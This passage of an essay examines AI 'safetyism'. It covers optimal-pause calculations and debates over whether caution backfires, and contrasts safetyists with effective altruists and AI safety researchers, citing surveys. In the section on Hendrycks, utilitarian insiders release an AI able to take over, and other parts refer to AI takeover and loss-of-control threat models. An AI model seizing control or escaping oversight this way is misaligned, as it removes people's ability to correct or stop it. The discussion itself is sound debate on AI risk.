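
| Yearly fall in AI risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
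| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly fall in risk is relative, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk down to 18%. Launching early is often better when progress is slow, because waiting lowers the risk so little. Very fast progress also keeps the wait short, because the work is soon done.

The formula behind the table is sensitive to the death rate. Waiting pays only if

*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) > *m*₀ − *m*₁,

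where *p*₀ is the starting risk, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5%, which matches an average of 40 years left to live. But at that rate about 205 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the real number.

With the real death rate of about 0.7%, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year grows from eight months to almost 12 years. That estimate is too long because people now alive will die at a rising rate as they age, but the best wait is probably still several years.

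Other assumptions matter about as much. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the table is to launch now. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the best choice is to wait 29 years, because the distant centuries that AI might add to their lives then count for little. Bostrom also grants that if effective anti-aging treatments came from somewhere else, it might make sense to wait 50 years.

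Readers on LessWrong objected to Bostrom's way of counting. Jan Kulveit argued that it leaves out things ordinary people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Another reader thought that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance", but that its implications were worth knowing because it might form part of a more plausible view.

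Häggström, the mathematician who uses "safetyist" without scorn, was harsher. In *Full speed ahead* he calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent", which sounds like someone defending a sacred value. But he adds "given the present circumstances", so he might not object in other circumstances. He is 58 and also fears that an AI apocalypse will kill him before he turns 65.

So the second premise is false as a claim about AI safety advocates in general. Binder and Bostrom quantify the tradeoff, and Häggström's objection is conditional. The premise may be true of some people, perhaps including some of those Barnett had in mind, but they can't be identified just by their support for a long pause.

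### Whether caution makes a catastrophe more likely

In *Boom*, Hobart and Huber call the ideology of safetyism "a civilizational danger", charging that a person could weigh every downside carefully and still make things worse. In the passage that Cafe Hayek reproduces, they don't explain how slowing AI would endanger anyone. Most obviously, a delay would leave people exposed for longer to other disasters, such as pandemics or wars, that AI might protect them from.

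In Binder's model, people should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the year's risk of some other existential disaster. If that other risk were 0.1% a year, a year's delay would have to cut the AI risk by roughly 0.1 percentage points. So Hobart and Huber could be right only if safety work achieves very little or the world is very dangerous without AI. They also assume that existential risks deserve great weight, although they complain in the same passage of an "obsession" with these risks.

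Three philosophers give a more detailed argument in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024). Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a fatal accident. They argue that AI safety measures may work like the chalk, given four premises:

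- A safety failure will certainly happen. (In a footnote they suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
- With safety measures, AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues don't object to all safety measures. Sterilizing surgical instruments, for example, doesn't obviously make them more dangerous later. They also consider three replies from defenders of AI safety. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Others want to limit the damage when safety fails, as a net would for the climber. A third group considers what happens before and after the first failure, since people might gain a great deal from AI beforehand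 or learn from the failure afterward.

The philosophers doubt that any of these will work. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices. Getting close to perfect safety takes ever more precision, while random destruction takes none. Even if safety and danger grow at the same pace, danger will sometimes pull ahead, and the results will be worse the more powerful AI has become.

Most of the argument depends on the first premise. Suppose that without safety measures, a failure is certain and kills a million people, and that with them, a failure has a 50% chance of happening and kills 1.5 million. The safety measures reduce the expected number of deaths from a million to 750,000, even though they make the worst case worse. Cappelen and colleagues would answer that no safety measure can keep the chance of failure down while AI grows more powerful without limit.

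But AI companies could stop building more powerful systems, and then they wouldn't need safety measures that let them continue. A LessWrong reader who had skimmed the paper said it seems to overlook pausing or halting, which that reader takes to be the main measure advocates want. Cappelen and colleagues do mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as a possible consequence of their argument. The argument therefore gives little help to people who want AI sooner, and counts most against safety work that lets companies build more powerful systems.

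Cappelen and Hawthorne are hardly accelerationists. In another paper, written with Simon Goldstein, they start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then look for ways humanity might survive. A commentary on that paper, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), calls this approach a "refreshing new perspective".

### Who ends up in control

In *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (Reason, September 2026), Matthew Petti argues that would-be regulators, some of whom lead AI companies, are pushing to keep the technology in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". He thinks a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public ignorant of what AI can do and without the tools to defend itself against harmful uses.

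Petti's main example is *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by several well-known people in AI safety. In the happier one, the American government forces the AI laboratories to merge under presidential control, and a benevolent AI ends up running a world government. Petti finds even this dystopian, and many readers will agree. But Toner credits Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, with pressing the AI safety community to take the risk of concentrated power seriously, so a scenario he helped write is weak evidence that the movement wants a monopoly.

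The general worry is reasonable, though, and Bostrom shares much of it. His 2026 paper lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. Developers might move to less scrupulous countries, or a national security exemption might push the work into the military. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance explosively afterward. A temporary pause might become permanent, or the apparatus needed to enforce it might outlast its purpose.

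Landau-Taylor calls it "very silly" to assume that slower AI development would be more careful. He says supporters of a slowdown can't explain how it would lead to more care. His one exception is Yudkowsky's plan to wait for breakthroughs in enhancing human intelligence.

Bostrom's explanation is that safety researchers have to work on weaker predecessors until AGI exists. Once it does, they can test the real system before anyone deploys it widely, and can use it to help with their research. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, AGI arrives after five years, and the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, before progress slows. If the risk was 50% at the start, the best pause lasts about 1.3 years. Bostrom made up these rates to illustrate the idea. The plan would fail if the system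 were too dangerous to test.

Toner, the former OpenAI board member who preferred "stasis" to "safetyism" as a name for the problem, gives the most useful reply to Petti because she accepts part of his complaint. Her 2025 essay, also published as *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI*, singles out Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. A "black ball" would destroy civilization, and protecting against one might require constant surveillance of the whole world. Toner takes the risks seriously, but she thinks much AI safety thinking fixates on black balls and fails to weigh the harm that the remedies would do if there weren't any.

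Toner prefers measures that don't require anyone to be in charge of everything. She suggests independent auditors, whistleblower protections and openness about what companies are doing. She also values freely available models, though she wants some precautions before companies release the most advanced ones. And she favors building technologies that defend against the dangers of other technologies. Someone who supports these measures could be very worried about extinction and still agree with Petti that the public needs knowledge and defenses.

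Toner's approach has less to offer someone who thinks a single careless developer could kill everyone. Auditors and whistleblowers might reveal the danger in time, but somebody would still have to stop that developer. She admits that she doesn't really have solutions, and that if black balls are real, humanity is probably doomed.

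## How safetyists differ from effective altruists

Critics of AI safety often treat safetyists and effective altruists as the same people. Wang's *INVESTIGATION* (2026), in the conservative student newspaper The Stanford Review, describes a "premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. In November 2026, Williams complained that effective altruists had become too close to the AI industry to stop it. Both could be partly right, because effective altruists disagree about AI and many work on other problems.

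### Why people confuse them

The two groups grew with funding from the same source. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gets most of its funds from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and paid for much of the early work on AI safety. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes the subject as a "one-donor field" until about 2023, when government funding, including from Britain, Canada and the European Union, overtook philanthropy.

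The two groups also share career paths. According to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and two others launched the Centre for Effective Altruism in February 2012 and made 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, part of it. Koehler (2025), who directs the web program at 80,000 Hours, explains in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* that the organization has since made AI its focus. Koehler wants the site to keep teaching ideas from effective altruism. Some people later move to AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving the foundation after almost seven years to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

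Safetyists and effective altruists started out in disagreement. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote a sharply critical post about Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Justen says the rationalist and Open Philanthropy camps still attack each other online.

Many people have recently stopped calling themselves effective altruists. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now call themselves only "people working on AI safety". In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) reports that some people in AI safety see effective altruism as a "legacy movement" that will fade away, and don't mind. He would rather it took on the arrival of AGI as part of its mission. The change of name makes it harder to say who is an effective altruist, since people can drop the label without changing their opinions.

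### The Ahmed study

The best-known academic study of these overlaps is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton. They argue that several communities have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They wanted to know how its members build it and keep it going, and they looked at four places where this happens:

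- web forums and career advising
- forecasts of AI progress
- AI safety research papers
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues found that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. The student takes a job building language models at a tech company and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. People like this bring the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy groups.

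Ahmed and colleagues call effective altruism's ideas "foundational" to AI safety, along with longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority) and the study of existential risk. They also point to the money that Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed to these causes in 2022. His fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt, but the community survived.

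This is good evidence about where the ideas came from and how they spread, but weaker evidence about who works on AI safety. Career advisers and forums exist partly to recruit people, so a researcher who looks there will meet more effective altruists than one who visits, say, a university computer security lab. The imaginary student ends up building language models, which a critic of safetyism would hardly expect.

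The field has also grown. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when there were about 1,300. These include work on misuse and security as well as extinction. Nobody has counted how many of the papers' authors are effective altruists, but it is unlikely that most are.

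### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studied bias in AI at Google until 2020, makes a stronger claim about origins. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), she wrote that effective altruism was driving AI research and creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems", ironically in the name of safety. In a 2024 paper, she and Émile Torres placed effective altruism in what they call the TESCREAL bundle, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Followers of the older movements hoped that technology would free people from their biological limits, bring about superintelligence or carry intelligent life into space.

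As Silva and Oduro summarize the paper, Gebru and Torres trace these ideologies to the eugenics movement and its ideas about intelligence. They also compare the bundle to a religion because it offers both a utopia and an apocalypse, since a technology that could remake the cosmos could also destroy humanity. On their account, fear of the apocalypse has made believers want to build superintelligence first.

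Torres has since argued more specifically that when Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, he meant anything that would prevent a cosmic utopia of digital "posthumans". On this reading, never building superintelligence would also be an existential catastrophe, and "aligning" an AI would mean getting it to deliver the utopia.

Some of the history is right. In the 1990s Yudkowsky, Bostrom and future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg were on the Extropians' mailing list, where people looked forward to the Singularity.

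The main objection to the label TESCREAL is that it groups together people who want opposite things. Torres applies it both to Demis Hassabis, who runs one of the largest AI laboratories, and to Yudkowsky, who wants to ban what Hassabis is building. In September 2026 Torres described it even more broadly, as "just a name for the Silicon Valley worldview". Torres could reply that the two men differ only about means, and Yudkowsky has indeed written of a "glorious transhumanist future". They may share the same ultimate hopes, but people arguing about safetyism want to know whether someone would slow AI down now.

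We also can't infer from an idea's origins whether it's true or why people hold it today. For example, a parent can want to keep a superintelligent AI from killing her children without having any opinion about digital posthumans.

### A method and a priority

Effective altruism is a method for choosing among causes, while safetyism is a decision to put one cause first. Applying the method requires facts or estimates, such as how likely AI is to kill everyone and whether anybody can do much about it. Two effective altruists who disagree about those facts can both apply the method correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

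If AI turned out to be almost certainly harmless, an effective altruist ought to look for the next most important problem, which might be malaria, while a safetyist who isn't an effective altruist might not take up another cause.

There are real people in all four combinations:

| | Puts preventing an AI catastrophe first | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Effective altruist** | Toby Ord | Global health donors; Matthew Barnett |
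| **Not an effective altruist** | Bill Joy; Dan Hendrycks | Timnit Gebru; Marc Andreessen |

Ord is a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. Justen cites Ord's book *The Precipice* as a sign that by 2019 the movement's leading thinkers saw AI as the most pressing existential threat of the next century. Ord is a safetyist in the neutral sense.

Donors to global health charities are the most obvious effective altruists who aren't safetyists. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one person who questioned Barnett about his startup called himself "a Global Health guy mostly" and said he wasn't deep into AI. Another user, whose own values hadn't changed, complained that effective altruists outside AI safety now get less from the community than they did in 2022.

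The safetyist position is older than the effective altruist movement. In 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired for moratoriums on whole fields of emerging technology, including the robotics and AI research that might lead to superintelligence. The Centre for Effective Altruism opened 12 years later.

The people who are neither safetyists nor effective altruists have little in common. Gebru is more concerned about the harm AI does now, while Andreessen wants AI sooner. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will transform society, but as a "normal" technology like electricity.

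Some people, such as Holly Elmore, are hard to place. She campaigns for a pause and called Barnett a "sellout and traitor", but she used to organize effective altruists at Harvard. Forum users couldn't agree on whether she was still a prominent member of the movement. Some thought she had knowingly given up influence in it because it was too cautious about stopping AI.

### Matthew Barnett and the utilitarian case for delay

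Barnett, who opposes slowing AI down, says he is still an effective altruist "in the senses that matter" because he supports choosing problems by their scale and opposes discriminating against foreigners or other species. He thinks the case for slowing AI rests on uncertain and questionable factual assumptions. One critic of his startup's aims agreed that he could keep the label, saying effective altruism is about doing the most good, not "doing good my way".

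That seems right. If the movement expelled everyone who doubted one empirical claim, it would no longer be a method for choosing among causes. The commenter from global health asked a harder question, which was whether Barnett would help others by giving the money away or expected the company's work to do good directly. An effective altruist who builds AI should answer this, just as one who wants to stop AI should explain why stopping it would help.

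*The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the same forum, challenges the idea that utilitarian reasoning obviously favors delay. In his calculation in "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom assumed that a catastrophe would leave no worthwhile lives in the future. But if an AI wiped out humanity and its successors then filled the galaxies with conscious, happy AIs, someone who counts all well-being equally might think that little had been lost. A strict utilitarian who wants delay therefore needs another premise, for example that AIs won't have experiences that matter morally, or that misaligned AIs would cause immense suffering.

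Most people would consider human extinction a disaster either way, but they are relying on a special concern for human beings, which a strict utilitarian isn't supposed to have.

### Dan Hendrycks's attack on utilitarians

Dan Hendrycks starts from the same feature of utilitarianism and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he argues that utilitarians at AI companies endanger humanity. He presents effective altruism as a source of the danger, but doesn't say in the essay whether he has ever called himself an effective altruist.

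Hendrycks criticizes total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize the sum of well-being across all sentient beings. On this view, if AIs are sentient, their well-being counts as much as ours. If they can also get more "pleasure per watt", the sum will be highest when they receive the resources and people don't. Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that, by his account, considers a compromise giving such AIs 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%.

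Hendrycks imagines that the public votes to keep humans in control of society. Utilitarians inside a company think this will deprive future AIs of an enormous amount of happiness, so they are tempted to release a system that can take over. Even if they don't want humans to go extinct, they might consider the risk worth taking.

The argument about the theory is strong if one accepts the assumptions about AI sentience, but the evidence about employees is much thinner. Hendrycks mentions marriages, and a house that Dario Amodei and Karnofsky shared in 2016. He also quotes an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. That is one researcher's estimate about the whole profession, so it doesn't show what effective altruists at Anthropic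 believe. Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

He suggests that once AI can do most AI research, the American government could block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" at the companies. This would presumably mean judging employees by their moral philosophy, and he doesn't say how officials should do that.

Effective altruists took the essay fairly calmly. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, the forum post that introduced it, called it an excellent article in which effective altruists "are fairly stereotyped!" The poster said in the comments that they didn't agree with its conclusions.

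The most useful reply was that a utilitarian who wants a universe of happy AIs still has to solve the alignment problem, because a misaligned AI might pursue goals that have nothing to do with anyone's happiness. So in practice such a utilitarian has a strong reason to go slowly. But this doesn't address Hendrycks's worry about what the same person would do with an AI they believed was aligned.

Another commenter objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions, as a slave owner might have done. Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, a theory that people should care more about those they are closely connected to. A commenter replied that, according to the theory's own paper, a family dog would have about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

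### A forum poll

A small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum gives some idea of what its users want done about AI. It came up in reply to a writer who no longer identifies as an effective altruist because, in Max Tegmark's terms, most of the movement is in the camp racing to build superintelligence "safely". There were 39 votes:

| Preferred policy | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% | 5 |
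| Pause now in some form | 26% | 10 |
| Pause at a particular event or threshold | 21% | 8 |
| Some other regulation | 31% | 12 |
| Neutral | 5% | 2 |
| Accelerate in a safe American lab | 5% | 2 |

Fifteen of the 39 voters wanted a pause now or no AGI at all, and eight more would pause later if something triggered it. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint that effective altruists are racing ahead. But the other 16 chose neither a pause nor a ban, which doesn't fit Wang's picture of a movement united behind a slowdown.

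The disillusioned writer replied that the movement's money and power were elsewhere. Nobody representing Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism or 80,000 Hours had voted, and neither had any large donors. Only one voter was among the 25 users with the most karma, the forum's reputation score. The poll is also weak evidence about ordinary effective altruists, because people who care a lot about AI were probably more likely to vote, and a single vote moves the result by more than 2.5 percentage points.

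### Whether effective altruists are too close to the industry

Williams's first complaint is about money and doesn't depend on anyone's moral theory. He published it on November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. His second complaint, which resembles Hendrycks's, is that effective altruists have become too open to handing the future to AI. He wants "humanists" to take the lead instead.

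Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, were major early investors in Anthropic in 2021. Justen reports that their stake, worth more than $500 million, went into a separate nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

Anthropic's stock market listing also made many employees rich. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) describes them as committed effective altruists, people "hiding in plain sight", or people who are at least curious about the movement. This description is hard to test, because an employee who denies being an effective altruist could be one of those hiding.

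Forum users have described how donations from AI company employees might distort effective altruists' judgment. Effective altruism sent people into AI companies because it ranked AI safety so highly. Some of those companies became enormously valuable, and employees now donate part of their wealth to effective altruist groups, some of which evaluate the same companies. Even an honest evaluator could hesitate to recommend something that would ruin its donors.

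Williams's article seems to have drawn no direct reply from prominent effective altruists in its first two weeks. But people in the movement had already given a reason for staying close to Anthropic. As Justen summarizes it, only a company with the most advanced models can do some kinds of safety research on them. Such a company can also warn governments of danger and make commitments that put pressure on its rivals. This argument depends on cautious people at the frontier still being willing to stop, so it doesn't answer Williams if their wealth has made them less willing.

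Other effective altruists agree that there's a problem. One said on the forum that they were "pretty shocked" that people discussing the share offering had said so little about conflicts of interest. Another proposed that groups with sensitive roles in AI policy refuse major gifts from people in the industry, or get long funding agreements with independent protection against losing the money. Other donors could also pay for critical reviews of work that might affect the industry donors' interests.

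## How safetyists differ from AI safety researchers

AI safety research is an occupation. Some people do it because it pays well or interests them, and others because customers won't buy a product that misbehaves. A safetyist believes that safety should come first, and may never have read a research paper. Many people are both, which is partly why critics treat the two as one group.

Three invented people show the difference. Maya works on the safety team of an AI company, where she trains models to follow instructions more exactly, and she wants AI to progress faster. Luis has no technical training and campaigns for a halt to AI development. Ingrid looks for ways to catch AI models deceiving their users because she fears that AI will drive humanity extinct.

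Suppose the government proposes delaying the next generation of models by a year so that outsiders can test them. Maya, an AI safety researcher, objects that a year is far too long to wait for some extra testing. Luis, who isn't a researcher, complains that a year is too short. Ingrid, also a safety researcher, supports the delay even though it will hold up her own experiments. Luis and Ingrid are safetyists, and Maya is not.

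If Ingrid had opposed the delay, her reason would matter. If she thought it would let a more reckless developer take the lead, she would still be putting the prevention of a catastrophe first.

It's easy to find real people who resemble Ingrid. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said there was at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety research nonprofit. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". These statements are good evidence of what the two men believe, but not of what either would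 give up to reduce the risk.

### How "safety" came to cover so much

Job titles are less informative because "safety" has more than one meaning. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the definition that engineers of aircraft, cars and power stations commonly use, under which a system is safe if it doesn't cause an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Harm to health mostly means death and injury, along with severe psychological damage such as trauma.

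Engineers can rarely eliminate a risk, so somebody has to decide how much of it is "unacceptable" in a given industry. This kind of safety involves a trade-off, so an engineer can spend a whole career on it without being a safetyist in the 2018 sense.

Fearnley and Habli argue that in AI the word has undergone "concept creep", Haslam's term, which Lukianoff and Haidt applied to campuses. It has widened in two directions:

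- **Horizontally**, to new kinds of harm. One is systemic injustice, such as hiring software that discriminates or propaganda that weakens democratic institutions. Another is existential risk.
- **Vertically**, to milder harm. Researchers now count anxiety and emotional dependence on chatbots, and some want safety tests for language models to include mental health.

On this account, the fear of extinction is a late addition to "safety". That seems odd, since extinction is the worst possible outcome for human health. Fearnley and Habli point out that existential risk also includes people losing control over their own future, which is not a physical injury. This is a good reason to call disempowerment a new kind of harm, but extinction looks more like the old kind, physical harm, on a much larger scale.

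They don't take a position on whether the widening is good overall. One benefit is that developers have to say which harms they mean when they argue that a system is safe. A drawback is that the word "safety" may stop meaning much. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American agency for workplace safety also taking charge of discrimination and layoffs.

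One person with "AI safety" in their job title might work on biased hiring software and another on AI takeover, and neither would necessarily think the other's problem urgent. Counting the members of a company's safety team will therefore give the wrong number of safetyists.

### AI ethics and AI safety

AI safety researchers have a reputation for quarreling with AI ethicists. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) dispute the stereotypes that ethicists care about current social harms, while safety researchers care about rogue superintelligence and see it as a technical problem.

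They do find real differences, arguably the most important of which is factual. People in AI safety generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build AI that nobody can control, while people in AI ethics think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Many of the two groups' other disputes, such as how to divide the funding, follow from this one. The groups also differ in their values. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while ethicists give priority to people who already bear most of the burdens.

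But both groups think technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same policies. An ethicist who thinks Ingrid's fears are science fiction might still welcome the one-year delay Ingrid wants, because it gives outsiders time to test for discrimination. Support for a particular rule is therefore weak evidence that someone is a safetyist.

AI safety and AI ethics also differ in their origins and methods. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), both fields took shape from the mid-2010s. AI safety began with the problem of making systems behave as people intend, which researchers often stated mathematically. AI ethics grew out of older studies of technology and society, and its researchers more often talk to the people a system affects.

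Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from both fields and interviewed 17. Those with technical specialties tended to value research on human subjects less than the others did, and they worked with other disciplines less often. But many of the technical interviewees criticized their own field's habits, such as reducing a complicated harm to one number. The study grouped people by specialty rather than by camp, so it shows a difference in training more clearly than a difference in beliefs about AI.

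### Safer and more useful at once

Maya and Ingrid might use the same techniques. One of the most common is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers people would rate highly. Christiano helped develop it at OpenAI, on a small safety team that also included Dario Amodei. The technique can teach a model to refuse to help with a crime, but it can also make a chatbot much better at doing what customers ask, which is what Maya's employer pays her for.

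This worries some safety researchers, who don't want to speed up the AI development they fear. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with safety experts published by the research group FAR AI in 2024, includes a question about whether the research they favored could backfire in this way. Interviewees often objected that any useful safety research can in principle help make AI more capable, and that the alternative is to do none.

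Ajeya Cotra, one of those interviewed, compared AI developers to people driving through fog in a landscape with spikes, a cliff and piles of gold. If the cars are already heading for the cliff, she would clear the fog, even though the drivers will then go faster to reach the gold. But she thinks work that adds "raw horsepower" without helping anyone understand or control AI is harmful.

Cotra's line separates Maya from Ingrid better than their job titles do. Maya would happily move to a project that only made models more powerful, while Ingrid would, or at least should, refuse.

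Companies can also exploit the overlap. Fearnley and Habli mention "safetywashing", or presenting an ordinary improvement in a model's abilities as an advance in safety. If a more capable model makes fewer mistakes, its developer can truthfully report better results on some safety tests without addressing the dangers of more capable models.

### How far safety experts disagreed

Even people who work on catastrophic risk don't all reach the safetyist's conclusion. FAR AI interviewed the 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and everyone invited took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Seven accepted some version of the story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. Seven wanted regulation, and two said they weren't enthusiastic about it. Three favored slowing AI down.

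Alex Turner opposed a pause. He would have liked AI progress to be naturally slower, but thought the proposals were a panicked response to "baseless" theories of how AI becomes dangerous. He noted that current models are good at working out what people mean, unlike the genies in old stories. He thought an AI takeover was possible if a person asked an AI to carry it out.

Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%. She was more worried that AI would permanently concentrate wealth and power in a few hands, which she put at about 5%. Her remedy was to speed up open-source AI, meaning models anyone can download and use. She added that free models might slow progress overall by taking revenue from companies like OpenAI. It's hard to say whether this makes her a safetyist, because the catastrophe she most wants to prevent isn't an AI takeover, and she wants to prevent it by giving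 more people access to AI.

Holly Elmore, the campaigner who called Barnett a traitor, was at the other end. She said that if she couldn't see why it was impossible for AI to cause problems, "I'm just going to assume that they're possible, and that is unacceptable". Taken literally, this comes close to demanding proof, and so to safetyism in the original sense. But she said it in conversation, and she also made practical proposals, such as giving governments emergency powers to shut down data centers.

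These numbers are only a rough guide. The interviewer didn't raise every topic with every person, so we can't conclude that the other 14 opposed a slowdown. Some of the strongest supporters of a halt were probably left out, because nobody from Yudkowsky's institute was available. The interviews are also almost three years old, and some of the experts may have changed their minds.

### What other AI researchers think

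Concern about catastrophe reaches well beyond safety specialists. The best-known evidence comes from a survey led by Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts, which has run it four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round, whose respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or journals. Over half of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a comparable disaster, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Alexander cited this survey against the idea of a corporate plot.

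The wording affects the answers somewhat. AI Impacts asks about extinction in several ways and assigns the versions at random. In the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. So the 2024 figure may not be much of an increase.

A more serious worry is that people who fear AI are more willing to fill in surveys about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large such an effect can be. Before an event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was around 50%, compared with 5% among researchers who answered a very similar question in the 2023 survey.

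AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains how Grace's team tried to avoid this problem in 2023. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered payment and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% took part. The most convincing check looked only at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so enthusiasts can't be the reason for that result.

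But this check also shows how little we can learn about safetyists from the survey. Someone who can't remember ever thinking about a subject isn't putting it ahead of anything else, but may still write down 5% when asked for a number.

The 72% figure has a similar weakness, because someone can want both more safety research and faster AI. An earlier survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found that 68% of researchers wanted safety to have higher priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. It described safety as including work that makes AI "better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". Maya does this kind of work, so she would surely have wanted it to have higher priority too.

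O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, came closer to asking about priorities. In June and July 2024 they surveyed 4,260 authors of AI papers, including some who only apply AI in other sciences. They object to surveys that treat researchers as forecasters, so they asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" These are some of the answers:

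| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

Even with the last two rows combined, only about 7% named anything like the safetyist's main concern. In the same survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

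The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 10% chance of disaster some day and still worry most about the fake videos circulating now. O'Donovan and colleagues had a lower response rate than Grace. They report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the answers they analyzed came from only about 4% of the people they invited. Their sample also differs from Grace's, so we can't subtract one result from the other. Still, many more AI researchers probably believe in the risk than rank it first.

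Opinion may have shifted since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced models. Favoring a slowdown or halt is closer to a safetyist position than any probability estimate is.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option of slowing down but didn't ask anyone to use it yet. Ingrid would sign it at once, and Maya might sign it too, as a precaution. Luis would probably ask why the signers still worked at those companies.

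## What would show that someone is committed

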